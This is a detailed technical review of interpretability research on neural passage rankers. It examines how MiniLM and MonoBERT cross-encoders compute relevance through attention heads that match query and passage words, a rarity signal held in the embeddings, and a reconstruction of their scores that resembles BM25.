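Lu and colleagues used patching to trace, one attention head at a time, how a cross-encoder turns matching words into a relevance score. They posted the first version of their paper in February 2025 and published the revision, *Pathway to Relevance*, that November. In both versions, they conclude that the ranker computes a form of BM25 that also counts related words. Some of the numbers changed in the revision and now support this conclusion slightly less strongly.

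The ranker, ms-marco-MiniLM-L-12-v2, is a compressed BERT-style model trained on MS MARCO. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, 144 in all. Models of this type are about a third the size of BERT-base and rank nearly as well. Askari and colleagues trained their own MiniLM ranker, which reached an nDCG@10 of 0.681 on TREC 2020, compared with 0.689 for their BERT-base ranker.

### Tracing a signal by path patching

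The method needs pairs of passages that differ by a single word. For a query about Quebec, they look like this:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Quebec is a small city in Canada. |
| Exact match added | Quebec is a small city in Canada. Quebec. |
| Related word added | Quebec is a small city in Canada. Toronto. |

To find the related word, Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o suggest 20 candidates and kept the one whose input vector in the ranker was closest to the query word's.

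The passages came from a dataset of 10,000 query-passage pairs built for *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*, a study of a bi-encoder. The researchers added a query word to the top 100 passages for each of about 6,800 MS MARCO queries, then kept the 100 queries whose scores changed most. This selection makes the signal easier to trace, but it also means that an extra query word changes scores more than usual for these queries, at least in the bi-encoder.

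In ordinary activation patching, all later layers respond to the activation copied from the other run, so the signal may reach the score by many routes. Path patching isolates one route, from a chosen sender to a chosen receiver, in four passes through the model:

1. Run the baseline passage and save every activation.
2. Run the passage with the added word and save every activation.
3. Run the baseline again, but give the sender its activation from pass 2. Hold everything else at its value from pass 1, except the receiver, which the model recomputes. Save the receiver's new activation.
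4. Run the baseline once more with the receiver's new activation in place, let the later layers respond as usual, and measure the change in the score.

Suppose the baseline scores 2.0 and the passage with the second "Quebec" scores 3.0. If pass 4 gives 2.4, the direct route from sender to receiver accounts for 0.4 of the 1.0 difference.

Lu and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They started with the score as the receiver and tested which heads send the signal directly to it. They then made those heads the receivers and repeated the search until they reached the input vectors. For the main searches, they used 2,000 random pairs from each of the two datasets, one with exact matches added and one with related words.

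### From a matching word to the score

The search produced three groups of heads, which work together with information about word rarity in the input vectors.

| Part | Location | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding matrix | Input vectors | Holds the rarity (IDF) of each word |
| Matching heads | 13 heads: one each in layers 0 to 4 (0.8, 1.7, 2.1, 3.1, 4.9) and layer 7 (7.9), two each in layer 5 (5.7, 5.9) and layer 6 (6.3, 6.5), and three in layer 8 (8.0, 8.1, 8.8) | Link query words to the same or related words in the passage |
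| Query contextualization heads | 8.10, 9.11 | Spread information about rare query words to the other query words |
| Relevance scoring heads | 10.1, 10.4, 10.7, 10.10 | Carry the result from the query words to [CLS] |

In a matching head, a query token attends most strongly to copies of itself and more weakly to related words. Its total attention to the passage tokens is a rough soft term frequency (soft-TF). Lu and colleagues checked this by correlating the attention between two words with the similarity of their vectors. The correlation averaged 0.50 in the 13 matching heads and 0.13 in the others. At 0.50, similarity accounts for only a quarter of the variation in attention, so attention in these heads also depends on other factors.

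The matching heads got the signal mainly from the input vectors and little from earlier layers. This doesn't show whether they use context, because the two passages in a pair differ only in one added word, so the difference between them necessarily starts in that word's input vector. If the heads compare words before context has shaped their vectors, they should have trouble telling the roofing "shingles" from the disease. To find out, researchers would have to compare passages that contain the same word in different senses.

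In heads 8.10 and 9.11, all the query tokens attend mainly to the one or two rarest words in the query. The correlation between attention and IDF is 0.78 for head 8.10 and 0.83 for head 9.11. For the query "Where is Wellesley", this gives the tokens "where" and "is" some of the matching signal that "Wellesley" has collected. BM25 has no counterpart to this exchange, since it scores each word on its own and adds the results. Lu and colleagues think the exchange strengthens the rare words before the final scoring, but they left the details for later work.

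In layer 10, the [CLS] token collects the signal from the query tokens. The four heads involved divide the query by rarity:

| Head | Correlation of attention with IDF | Average IDF of the attended words |
|---|---|---|
| 10.1 | 0.88 | 2.70 |
| 10.4 | 0.78 | 2.17 |
| 10.7 | 0.80 | 1.98 |
| 10.10 | 0.21 | 1.46 |

Attention heads are well suited to this kind of weighting. If a head's attention weights depend on how rare the query words are and its value vectors contain their soft-TF, it outputs a sum of IDF × soft-TF, as in BM25. The patching results support this account. The matching heads act through the scoring heads' value vectors, and patching the route into their query vectors, which help determine where [CLS] attends, hardly changed the score. Because attention weights add up to one, a single head computes a weighted average over the query's words, whereas BM25's sum can grow with each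 additional word that matches.

A simplified example of the calculation compares two passages, "Wellesley is a college in Massachusetts" and "Amherst is a college in Massachusetts". The rarity weights come from an illustration in *Pathway to Relevance*, and the matching scores are invented.

| Query word | Rarity weight | Matching score, Wellesley passage | Matching score, Amherst passage |
|---|---|---|---|
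| where | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| is | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Wellesley | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.58 | 0.24 |

The rare word accounts for 95% of the first total. The Amherst passage doesn't mention Wellesley, but it still gets partial credit for naming a related place.

### Whether exact and related words take the same route

Lu and colleagues compared each head's patching effect for an added exact match with its effect for an added related word. In the first version of the paper, the two sets of effects on the final score correlated at 0.9996. They concluded that the ranker treats exact and semantic matches similarly.

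| Comparison of exact and related words | February 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of effects on the final score | 0.9996 | 0.99 |
| Correlation of effects on the relevance scoring heads | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| Size of the effects in the four scoring heads | Very similar | Larger for exact matches |

The revised figures still support a largely shared route. But a correlation near 1 means only that the same heads matter in the same proportions, so it would not change if every effect of a related word were a tenth as large. A few heads with large effects can also dominate a correlation across 144 heads when most of the others have little effect.

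The choice of related words may also have raised the correlation. Their input vectors were all close to the query word's, so a head that compares input vectors should respond to them much as it does to an exact match. For a looser paraphrase, such as "gestation" for "pregnant", the model might depend more on context and use a different mechanism.

Ablation provides more evidence that the matching heads are important. Lu and colleagues replaced the output of all 13 with its average, which removes whatever is specific to a given passage. The ranker's raw score is a log-odds value, so it can be converted into a probability of relevance:

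| Passages | Average score, intact | Average score, heads ablated | As probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match added | 5.146 | −4.394 | 0.99 → 0.01 |
| Related word added | −1.998 | −4.611 | 0.12 → 0.01 |

Without these heads, the average score is very low for both sets, as expected if the ranker could no longer find matches. The scores could also fall if removing 13 heads disrupted the model in general, and neither version of the paper reports the effect of ablating 13 other heads. Path patching makes general disruption a less likely explanation, because it links the same heads to the score by a specific route.

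Before the ablation, passages with an added query word scored about 7 points higher on average than passages with an added related word, even though both sets are supposed to come from the same 10,000 pairs, with one word added to each passage. The paper doesn't say whether the original passages were in fact the same. If they were, an exact match is worth far more than a related word, and the claim that the ranker treats them similarly needs a large qualification. Otherwise, the two rows cannot be compared.

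### Repetition and passage length

Lu and colleagues tested whether the matching heads, like BM25, give less weight to each further repetition of a query word. They had GPT-4o write five sentences that referred to the word only by a pronoun, such as "It is in Canada. It is fun." They then replaced the pronoun with the word, one sentence at a time. In most matching heads, attention to the word rose sharply with the first occurrence and only slightly with later ones.

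Part of this pattern follows from the arithmetic of attention, because a head scales its weights to add up to one. Suppose each of m matching tokens contributes an amount a before the scaling, and all the other tokens together contribute c. The share of attention on the matches is then:

m × a / (m × a + c) = m / (m + c / a)

BM25's term-frequency factor has the same form, tf / (tf + k), where k grows with passage length. If one match receives half of the attention, two receive 67% and five receive 83%. Extra words in the passage increase c, which reduces the matches' share. Any head that attends to matching words will tend to show saturation, so the curve is weak evidence that the ranker learned this part of BM25 from relevance labels, though it may still benefit from saturation.

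The evidence on length is contradictory. Lu and colleagues found that appending up to five irrelevant sentences to each passage lowered its relevance score. *Pathway to Relevance* reports in its main text that attention to the matches also fell, as a BM25-like length penalty would require. But the appendix and the first version report that attention to passage tokens generally rose, whether or not they matched a query word. There, the researchers suggest that attention mixes several signals, which the model later separates. If attention does rise with length, the matching heads alone can't explain the lower score, and the length penalty must come from a part of the model the study did not identify.

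### Editing the rarity of a word

Choi and colleagues had already read IDF from BERT's input vectors with a linear probe. Lu and colleagues looked for it in MiniLM by splitting the embedding matrix, which holds one input vector for each of 30,522 tokens, into simpler components:

W = σ₀u₀v₀ᵀ + σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

This is a singular value decomposition. Each component has a direction v that all the tokens share, a list u that gives the amount of that direction in each token's vector, and a number σ that measures the component's overall strength. The strongest component comes first.

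The first list, which Lu and colleagues call U0, has a correlation of −0.71 with the IDF of words in MS MARCO. The minus sign is unimportant, because flipping the signs of both u and v leaves the matrix unchanged. A single number per token accounts for about half of the variation in IDF (0.71² ≈ 0.51). The probe on BERT's full input vectors reached a correlation of 0.97, so other components probably contain rarity information too.

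To test whether the ranker uses U0, the researchers scored two artificial passages, "computer computer computer" and "science science science", for the query "computer science department number". When they edited the U0 value of "computer" to make the word seem rarer, the first passage's score rose more than the second's. Making the word seem more common had the opposite effect. The trend reversed slightly at some strengths of the edit.

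*Pathway to Relevance* also reports that [CLS] attended more to "computer" in head 10.1 as the edit made the word artificially rarer, and less as the edit made it more common. The edit therefore affects both the score and the head that seemed to select rare words, as the BM25 account predicts.

The edit changes the vector for "computer" in both the query and the passage, so it could also change how strongly the two copies match. Greater similarity alone would not easily explain why the score falls when the edit goes in the opposite direction. The average correlation between the matching heads' scores and U0 is only 0.14, which is some evidence that these heads measure something other than rarity. Still, the test would be more convincing with real passages, since passages of one repeated word are far from normal text.

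In a more practical test, the researchers inserted offensive words into passages and selected 17,537 cases in which the insertion raised the score. Reducing the offensive word's importance through U0 put the altered passage below the clean one in 80.4% of cases. Even with a very strong edit, by a factor of −1,200, nDCG fell only 1.4%, to 0.986. This shows that one word's influence can be changed with little harm to other rankings. But an edit that strong may make the word unrecognisable to the ranker, so the test adds little to the evidence that U0 represents rarity.

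### Rebuilding the scores from the parts

If the account is right, a simple formula built from these parts should predict the ranker's scores. Lu and colleagues fitted this one:

score ≈ constant + Σ (aᵢ × rᵢ + bᵢ × Mᵢ + cᵢ × rᵢ × Mᵢ)

The sum runs over the query tokens. Each token's rarity rᵢ is its U0 value with the sign reversed. Its matching score Mᵢ is a weighted sum of its attention to the passage in the 13 matching heads, with weights fitted by linear regression. The product rᵢ × Mᵢ corresponds to BM25's IDF × TF.

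On MS MARCO queries of up to five tokens, the predictions had a correlation of 0.82 with the ranker's scores, compared with 0.42 for BM25. The researchers then tried queries of up to 22 tokens from 12 BEIR datasets, taking the top ten BM25 passages for each query, for a total of 278,194 query-passage pairs. They fitted a separate regression for each query length, using 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing.

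| Measure | Reconstruction | BM25 | Random features | Ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median correlation with the ranker's scores | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.00 | – |
| Mean rank correlation with the ranker | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.00 | – |
| Mean nDCG@10 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.51 |

The square of a correlation gives the share of variance that a linear prediction explains. The reconstruction explains about 71% of the variance in the ranker's scores (0.84² ≈ 0.71) and leaves about 29% unexplained. BM25 explains about 21% of the variance. The 13 heads and U0 therefore contain much of the information behind the scores, including on datasets far from the ranker's training data.

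This is good evidence that the parts matter, but weaker evidence that they combine as in BM25. The regression can give different weights to different heads and query positions, with up to 27 coefficients per query token if every head has its own weight in both terms that use matching scores, while BM25 has two adjustable constants. The regression also takes its inputs from inside the ranker, whereas BM25 uses only the text. The only control was a set of random features, and a fairer one would use attention from 13 other heads in the same regression. The researchers fitted new weights on the new datasets, so the good fit there does not show that one formula works everywhere.

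The high correlation also overstates how well the reconstruction reproduces rankings. The term aᵢ × rᵢ depends only on the query, so it is the same for all of a query's passages. It can help predict which queries have higher scores, but not how each query's passages are ordered. The rank correlation is more informative because it appears to compare passages within single queries, since its standard deviation for random features was 0.38, about what chance produces in lists of eight passages. The rank correlation averaged 0.66, with a standard deviation of 0.31, so the reconstruction followed the ranker closely for some queries and poorly for others.

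Lu and colleagues also report that the reconstruction reaches 88.4% of the ranker's nDCG@10. But with only BM25's top ten passages to sort, even random features reach about 69%. The reconstruction therefore recovers (0.45 − 0.35) / (0.51 − 0.35), or about 63%, of the ranker's advantage over random features. BM25 scored slightly higher than the ranker but agreed with its order much less than the reconstruction did, so two methods can have similar nDCG and still order the passages differently.

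The choice of candidates limits the test in other ways. Like other tests on passages that BM25 fetched, the test cannot show how well the reconstruction works when a passage matches the query only through related words. Passages in BM25's top ten also tend to have similar BM25 scores, and this narrow range may make BM25's correlation with the ranker's scores lower than it would be on a more varied set of passages.

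The fit also doesn't show that the ranker computes BM25 rather than another word-matching formula. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that it might equally well implement plain TF-IDF or query likelihood. These formulas also add up evidence from individual query words, and a regression with flexible weights is poorly suited to telling them apart. "A weighted soft count of matching words" would describe the result more cautiously than "BM25".

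Several things could account for the other 29%. The regression is linear, so it may miss nonlinear parts of the ranker's computation. The researchers used path patching to study the attention heads but did not analyse the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately after attention and hold about two thirds of the weights in a standard BERT layer. Vast and colleagues later found that some feed-forward neurons are also important in cross-encoders. Knowledge from pretraining may contribute too.

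The patching experiments also tested only words added at the end of a passage, and the list of heads in MiniLM could change if the words were added elsewhere. Results from the bi-encoder TAS-B suggest that position matters. *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* found three relevant heads, while the original study had found four. In *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models* (2025), three of the heads that had been strongest for appended words had the least effect in another comparison.

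When Askari and colleagues added the BM25 score to the input of their MiniLM ranker, nDCG@10 rose from 0.681 to 0.710 on TREC 2020 and from 0.419 to 0.424 on the MS MARCO development set. The gains are small, especially on the larger set, which is consistent with the ranker already computing much of BM25 but not all of it.

### Why probes of RankLlama found no BM25 score

Chowdhury and colleagues found no clear linear trace of BM25 in RankLlama, a much larger ranker. This doesn't necessarily contradict the MiniLM result, because a ranker can compute something like BM25 without storing the BM25 score anywhere.

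Even in MiniLM, the soft count differs from BM25. BM25's correlation with MiniLM's final scores is 0.46, so a linear probe that could read those scores perfectly would predict BM25 with an R² of only about 0.21. Chowdhury and colleagues counted a property as strongly present when R² was above 0.85. A soft count gives credit for words that BM25 ignores, so it resembles BM25 less as it gets better at finding them.

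In MiniLM, each query token holds its own share of the matching signal until the heads in layer 10 combine these shares in [CLS]. Chowdhury and colleagues probed an average over all tokens, which could easily obscure a total held in one token. Their BM25 target also used an unusual IDF, based on only 100 passages per query. Their probes did find query coverage and length-adjusted term frequency, which a BM25-like computation could use.

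This makes the findings compatible, but if RankLlama also computes a soft word count, it must do so differently from MiniLM. RankLlama's tokens can attend only to earlier tokens, and the query comes first, so query tokens can't attend to matching words in the passage, as MiniLM's do. Passage tokens would have to attend to the query instead. *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* reports that ranking training increased attention from passage to query in the middle layers but generally reduced attention between identical words.

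### Matching words or matching meaning

The computation in MiniLM is semantic in a limited sense: it can match different words with related meanings, though the relation can be loose. Toronto and Quebec are both Canadian cities, but a passage about one does not usually answer a question about the other. A count that gives credit for such words measures whether a passage is on the right topic more than whether it answers the question.

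The reconstruction doesn't represent word order directly either, because it adds up attention to all passage tokens wherever they occur. The ranker has position vectors, so order may influence the attention weights, but the formula has no term for who did what to whom. For the query "flights from Oslo to Rome", a passage about flights from Rome to Oslo would match nearly as well.

Soft matching could even look like answer recognition. For "Where is Wellesley", "where" might attend to "Massachusetts" because questions with "where" often occur with place names. Naming a place would then raise a passage's score, and a wrong place would raise it as much as the right one. Something similar might explain why the BERT ranker that MacAvaney and colleagues tested hardly distinguished true answers from false ones of the same type. This is speculation, since Lu and colleagues did not test question words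 separately.

A weighted soft count would fit the finding that BERT rankers without word order still beat BM25 by a wide margin. It fits less well with the paired-document tests, in which BERT tended to score passages below their originals when they were shuffled or had likely queries added at the end. Those tests used a larger model, so MiniLM may behave differently. Lu and colleagues also suggest that BERT did poorly on retrieval axioms because earlier studies tested each axiom alone, while the ranker combines several. Völske and colleagues tried a combination of 20 axioms, but it also did poorly on BM25 itself, so it was not a fair test of this idea.

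How much the soft count matters depends on the candidate passages. It can separate a passage about Wellesley from one about roofing, but when ten passages all mention Wellesley and use similar vocabulary, their soft counts will be close. Which one ranks first may then depend on the part of the score that the reconstruction misses.

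## How relevance information travels in three cross-encoders

In MiniLM, the matching signal goes from the passage to the query tokens and reaches [CLS] only near the end. Three groups studied larger BERT rankers layer by layer between 2019 and 2021. Their accounts differ on when the query and the passage begin to exchange information, and on how far attention weights can explain a score. Vast and colleagues studied both questions again in 2026, using three cross-encoders of different sizes.

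### Early studies of BERT's layers

*Understanding the Behaviors of BERT in Ranking* reports an experiment that deleted words from passages. For the query "What is a macchiato coffee drink", the passage words "macchiato" and "coffee" most influenced a BERT-large ranker's score. Conv-KNRM, an older neural ranker, depended instead on "visible mark", a phrase more loosely related to the query.

The same study measured attention for 100 queries. The markers [CLS] and [SEP] received the most, and deleting them lowered the mean reciprocal rank by 15%. Stopwords such as "the" received as much attention as other words, yet deleting them did not change the mean reciprocal rank. Judging importance by attention would therefore greatly overrate the stopwords.

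This can happen for two reasons. First, a head's weights add up to one, so the weight must go somewhere even when there is nothing useful to link. Second, the weight determines only how much of a token's value vector the head copies. If values were single numbers, a token with a weight of 0.8 and a value of 0.1 would contribute 0.08, while one with a weight of 0.2 and a value of 2 would contribute 0.4.

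In *An Analysis of BERT in Document Ranking*, Zhan, Mao and colleagues (2020) found that very common tokens, such as full stops, receive surplus attention. The overall distribution of attention did not differ significantly between relevant and irrelevant passages. Using other methods, they also found that the query tokens gather information from the passage, while the vectors of the passage tokens depend little on the query. In their account, the query and the passage first take in context separately, then interact, and finally the model combines the results. If that is right, a search engine could do part of the work on each passage in advance. It is unclear how the layers in this study line up with those in other studies, because the published code uses a 12-layer BERT-base ranker but Vast and colleagues say the experiments used the 24-layer version.

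Jiang, Tang and colleagues, in *How Does BERT Rerank Passages?* (2021), did not use attention weights at all. They added noise to the output of one layer of a BERT-large ranker:

new output = μ × original output + (1 − μ) × noise

For each query-passage pair, they adjusted μ, which has a separate value for every number in the output, to let through as little information as possible while preserving the prediction. The tokens whose information survives are the important ones. To check the method, they deleted the tokens it rated highest. This lowered the predicted probability of the correct label by 0.565, compared with 0.135 for the same share of tokens chosen at random and 0.265 for those chosen by a common gradient-based method.

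Across 1,000 relevant pairs, the importance of [CLS] fell from layer 1 to layer 7, fluctuated until layer 16, then rose until it was the most important token in layer 24. This is consistent with an earlier result from the 2019 study, where computing the score from the [CLS] vectors of all 24 layers gave an MRR@10 of 0.306, compared with 0.337 for the last layer alone.

Jiang and colleagues also concluded that BERT still relies on exact matches. For 105 queries, they measured how far the important query tokens and the important passage tokens overlapped. The average overlap fell almost steadily from the first to the fiftieth passage in BERT's ranking, with a rank correlation of −0.98. The correlation is this strong partly because averaging over queries removes most of the variation between individual passages. Relevant passages also tend to contain the query's words anyway, so the overlap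 may not show that BERT relies on exact matches. The same objection applies to Rau and Kamps's comparison with BM25's ranking.

Jiang and colleagues' test of sentence order helps interpret ABNIRML's finding that shuffling sentences lowers BERT's scores. With the original passages, BERT put a relevant passage first for 29 of the 105 queries. Swapping the first two sentences reduced this to 23, and reversing the whole sentence order reduced it to 19. They infer that BERT favours passages with the important information at the start. Reordering can also separate a pronoun from the name it refers to, which may account for some of the loss.

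Lu and colleagues later traced a route in MiniLM that agrees with parts of all three accounts. Exact and related words matter, the query tokens collect the signal, and [CLS] receives it late. The route conflicts with the order Zhan and colleagues proposed, because MiniLM's matching heads start in layer 0, before the tokens have taken in any context. *Pathway to Relevance* classes the earlier studies as correlational, which gives its patching results more weight. But these results come from one small model, so they don't establish what happens in BERT-base or BERT-large.

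### Three rankers and four methods

Vast and colleagues compared MiniLM with two sizes of MonoBERT, as Nogueira and Cho's type of ranker is now usually called. They tested the models on the 226 queries of the 2019 to 2022 TREC Deep Learning tracks and on six datasets that differ from the training data and cover finance, biomedicine, Covid-19 research, news and general questions. The last two rows of the table show each model's average nDCG@10 for re-ranking BM25's top 100 passages.

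| | BM25 | MiniLM | MonoBERT-base | MonoBERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | – | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Heads per layer | – | 12 | 12 | 16 |
| Parameters | – | 33 million | 110 million | 340 million |
| Four TREC tracks | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Six other datasets | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

The three rankers perform almost equally well, so any internal differences are different ways of reaching about the same quality. Patching every head of three models on ten datasets would have taken too much computation, so the researchers combined four methods that needed less.

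**Neuron attribution** estimates how much each part of the model contributes to the output. It starts from an input in which padding tokens replace some of the text and moves to the real input in small steps. At each step it multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by the output's sensitivity to that neuron, and then adds up the products:

importance = Σ (change in output per unit of activation) × (change in activation)

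Suppose a neuron's activation rises by 0.5 without affecting the output, and then by another 0.2 while the output rises by 2 per unit of activation. The neuron's importance is 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Vast and colleagues defined the output as the difference between the scores of a relevant and a non-relevant passage for the same query, converted to a value between 0 and 1. Parts of the model therefore receive high importance when they help separate the two passages. They applied the method to attention heads and feed-forward neurons.

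**Learned masks** show which routes the model can do without. The input has five parts: [CLS], the query, the first [SEP], the passage and the second [SEP]. A head can move information from any part to any part, which makes 25 routes per head. The researchers trained a mask weight for each route with this loss:

loss = average of (original score − masked score)² + λ × sum of the mask weights

The first term preserves the scores, and the second favors masks that close as many routes as possible. The final masks kept about 9% of MiniLM's 3,600 routes, 15% of MonoBERT-base's 3,600 and 21% of MonoBERT-large's 9,600. The masks lowered nDCG@10 by at most 0.03 on any dataset, and no loss was statistically significant. The researchers chose the cut-off between open and closed routes by hand and had trouble finding a good setting for MonoBERT-large, so its mask is less reliable.

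To test a route directly, the researchers blocked it by setting its attention weights to zero in every head, from the first layer up to a chosen layer. They then re-ranked BM25's top 100 passages.

**Attention contrasts** compare a head's attention for relevant and non-relevant passages. The researchers found the highest weight each query token gave to any passage token, then averaged these maximums over the query tokens. They also measured the spread of the head's attention with the entropy −Σ p log p. With four tokens, the entropy is 0 if all the weight is on one of them and log 4, or about 1.39, if the weight is divided evenly. If the average maximum is higher and the entropy lower for relevant passages, the head is concentrating on particular tokens in those passages.

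This last method depends on attention weights. Researchers have disputed their value as explanations since 2019, when Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued that they often don't correspond to what affects a prediction. Comparing relevant with non-relevant passages removes part of the problem, because a head that always puts surplus weight on the same tokens will show little difference between the two. But a difference in attention doesn't prove that the score depends on the head, so Vast and colleagues trust the patterns only because other methods support them.

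### From the passage to [CLS]

Attribution and masks show broadly the same sequence in all three models. In the early and middle layers, information moves within the query, within the passage, and between the two in both directions. In later layers, it moves mostly into the query tokens, for example in layers 8 and 9 of MiniLM (counted from zero). In the last few layers, it moves into [CLS].

The query and passage therefore start exchanging information in the early layers, while the model is also taking in context. Zhan and colleagues had proposed that the exchange came afterward. Information flow in both directions matters at this stage, whereas the 2020 study had questioned the importance of the flow from query to passage.

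Blocking gives more direct evidence:

| Blocked attention, in all layers | Effect on ranking |
|---|---|
| Between passage tokens | Worse, but far above random order in all three models |
| Within and between the query and the passage | No better than random on the TREC tracks; on other datasets, the MonoBERT models kept part of their quality |
| From every token to [CLS] | Random |

Blocking attention between passage tokens in the early layers had little effect on ranking quality. Quality began to drop when the block extended to about layer 7 in MiniLM, layer 9 in MonoBERT-large and somewhat earlier in MonoBERT-base. A passage whose tokens cannot attend to each other is close to a list of separate words, so the result fits the finding that soft word matching accounts for much of a ranker's quality. The result doesn't prove that finding, because passage tokens could still receive context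 from each other through the query tokens.

Blocking all attention to [CLS] did not reduce quality until the block reached the last few layers. This was especially clear for MiniLM and MonoBERT-base. The result agrees with Jiang and colleagues, who used a different method.

Another test seems to contradict this result for MonoBERT-base. Vast and colleagues applied each model's final scoring layer to the [CLS] vector at every earlier layer. The resulting probabilities for relevant and non-relevant passages were similar up to layer 7 in MiniLM and layer 18 in MonoBERT-large, but in MonoBERT-base they differed from about layer 3 onward. Both results can be true if [CLS] collects information early in MonoBERT-base and, when a block prevents this, collects it again later. The early information would then be present but not necessary.

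The models also differ in how they move relevance information to [CLS] and how they process it afterwards. MiniLM moves it within one to three layers, mainly from the query tokens, and changes it little afterwards. In MonoBERT-large, the transfer takes more layers and draws on both the query and the passage, and the feed-forward layers continue to process the information in [CLS]. MonoBERT-base is in between. Part of the evidence comes from linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions in a set of vectors that best separate given classes. Relevant and non-relevant passages became steadily easier to separate from layer to layer in MiniLM's query tokens, passage tokens and [CLS], but only in [CLS] in the MonoBERT models.

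Vast and colleagues chose not to use probes, but their analysis is in effect a probe, and it cannot show that the score depends on the separation it finds. The conclusion about MiniLM does have independent support, because Lu and colleagues approximated the model's scores with a simple formula based on matches at the query tokens and word rarity. The comparison suggests that such a formula would fit MonoBERT-large less well, though Vast and colleagues did not test this.

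Vast and colleagues used the sequence to design a faster ranker. *MICE* (2026) studies which interactions between the parts of the input a cross-encoder needs, and the design keeps three steps. The query and the passage take in context separately in the first layers, then information moves from the passage to the query, and finally it moves from the query to [CLS]. They report much lower latency and better results on unfamiliar datasets. The first step is closer to the 2020 account than to their own measurements, which show an exchange from the early layers on. A ranker may therefore be able to do without the early exchange, even though ordinary cross-encoders use it.

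### Exact matches and matches between different words

Vast and colleagues used the attention contrasts to identify heads that focus on particular passage tokens when the passage is relevant. They then checked whether these heads link identical tokens (exact matches) or different ones, which they count as semantic matches.

| | MiniLM | MonoBERT-base | MonoBERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent heads for identical tokens | 4.9, 7.9 | 3.0, 4.3 | 11.13, 15.13 |
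| Prominent heads for different tokens | 9.2 | 8.2, 9.9 | 15.9, 17.9 |
| Layers with matching heads | 1 to 10 | 1 to 10 | Mostly 9 to 23 |

Heads that link different tokens are generally in later layers than heads that link identical ones. This is plausible, since a head needs some context to recognise that two different words mean the same thing in a particular passage. But in MonoBERT-large, heads 15.9 and 15.13 are in the same layer, although one links different tokens and the other identical ones.

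The label "semantic" also covers some word matching. "Pregnant" and "pregnancy" are different tokens, so the method counts a link between them as semantic, though BM25 software that strips word endings might match them too. Vast and colleagues acknowledge that their method underestimates this kind of word matching. In later layers, each token's vector also contains information about its neighbours, so a head that links "cats" in the query to "pregnant" in the passage may be responding to the word "cats" next to "pregnant". The two tokens' identities are therefore a poorer guide to what the head compares in these layers, where most semantic heads appear.

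Lu and colleagues reported that the same MiniLM heads handle both exact matches and related words, and head 9.2 is not among their 13 matching heads. This need not be a contradiction, because their related words were all close to the query word and head 9.2 may handle looser matches that depend on context. Patching this head with looser paraphrases would show whether it affects the score.

The two studies agree closely on the exact-matching heads. Of the ten MiniLM heads with the highest attribution, eight are among the 13 that Lu and colleagues found by patching. Ten heads picked at random from the 144 would include only about one of those 13 (10 × 13 / 144 ≈ 0.9). The patching study used single added words as inputs, while the later study used whole relevant and non-relevant passages from ten datasets. The overlap despite this difference makes it unlikely that the matching heads are an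 artefact of the added words.

For the larger models there is no patching study to compare with, but the other methods partly support one another:

| Of the ten heads with the highest attribution | MiniLM | MonoBERT-base | MonoBERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand out in the attention contrasts | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Mask keeps an exchange between query and passage | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Among the matching heads found by patching | 8 | – | – |

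About half of the most important heads in the MonoBERT models show no clear matching pattern. Some may spread context or move information to [CLS], and Vast and colleagues say they don't yet understand others.

They also examined how a head matches words. A head computes its attention score for two tokens with vectors x and y as xᵀWy, where the matrix W combines the head's query and key weights. If W were the identity matrix, the score would be the dot product of x and y, which is high when the vectors are similar. A matching head should therefore have a W that behaves somewhat like the identity. The head should also favour links between the query and the passage over links within either text, because every token is most similar to itself and would otherwise match itself. Most matching heads met both conditions, but some did not, so this explains only part of their behaviour.

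### Hard negatives and model size

The comparisons so far use easy negatives, which almost any matching method would separate from relevant passages. Vast and colleagues repeated the comparison with hard negatives, which were passages that assessors had judged non-relevant or that BM25 had retrieved. The differences in attention shrank in all three models. Heads 4.9 and 7.9 in MiniLM and heads 4.3 and 8.2 in MonoBERT-base still stood out, but heads 11.13 and 15.13 in MonoBERT-large no longer did.

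Vast and colleagues conclude that shared vocabulary misleads the matching heads, and that the smaller models are more resistant. "Misleads" may be too strong, because a hard negative does contain many of the query's words, and a head that links identical tokens should respond to them whether or not the passage answers the question. Heads 4.9 and 7.9 may distinguish relevant passages from hard negatives because they use some context, or simply because relevant passages contain more matches.

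The weaker contrast also doesn't mean that MonoBERT-large ranks hard negatives too high, because the researchers kept only passages that the model had classified in agreement with the human label. The model correctly rejected every hard negative in the comparison, so other parts of it must have separated these passages from relevant ones. Because of this selection, the contrasts describe how the rankers work when they are right and may not hold for their errors.

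Size may not be the cause of the difference. MonoBERT-large learned from single passages labelled relevant or not. MonoBERT-base, which Vast and colleagues trained themselves, learned to pick one relevant passage from a group with seven negatives, and MiniLM's developers probably also used a loss that compares passages. Comparing passages could encourage a model to look for what separates a good match from a near miss. Vast and colleagues attribute the greater robustness to the loss. The models also differ in pretraining. MiniLM learned to imitate the attention patterns of a larger model, while BERT learned to fill in hidden words and judge whether one sentence follows another. Because the three models differ in so many ways, researchers can't isolate a single cause. To measure the effect of size, they would have to train models of several sizes in the same way.

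### Signs of non-relevance in MiniLM

In one experiment, the researchers prevented [CLS] from receiving anything except its own vector in every layer, yet MiniLM kept about 80% of its ranking quality. A random order keeps only about a third on these datasets. This result should be impossible, since the score comes from [CLS] and apparently no information about the passage could reach it.

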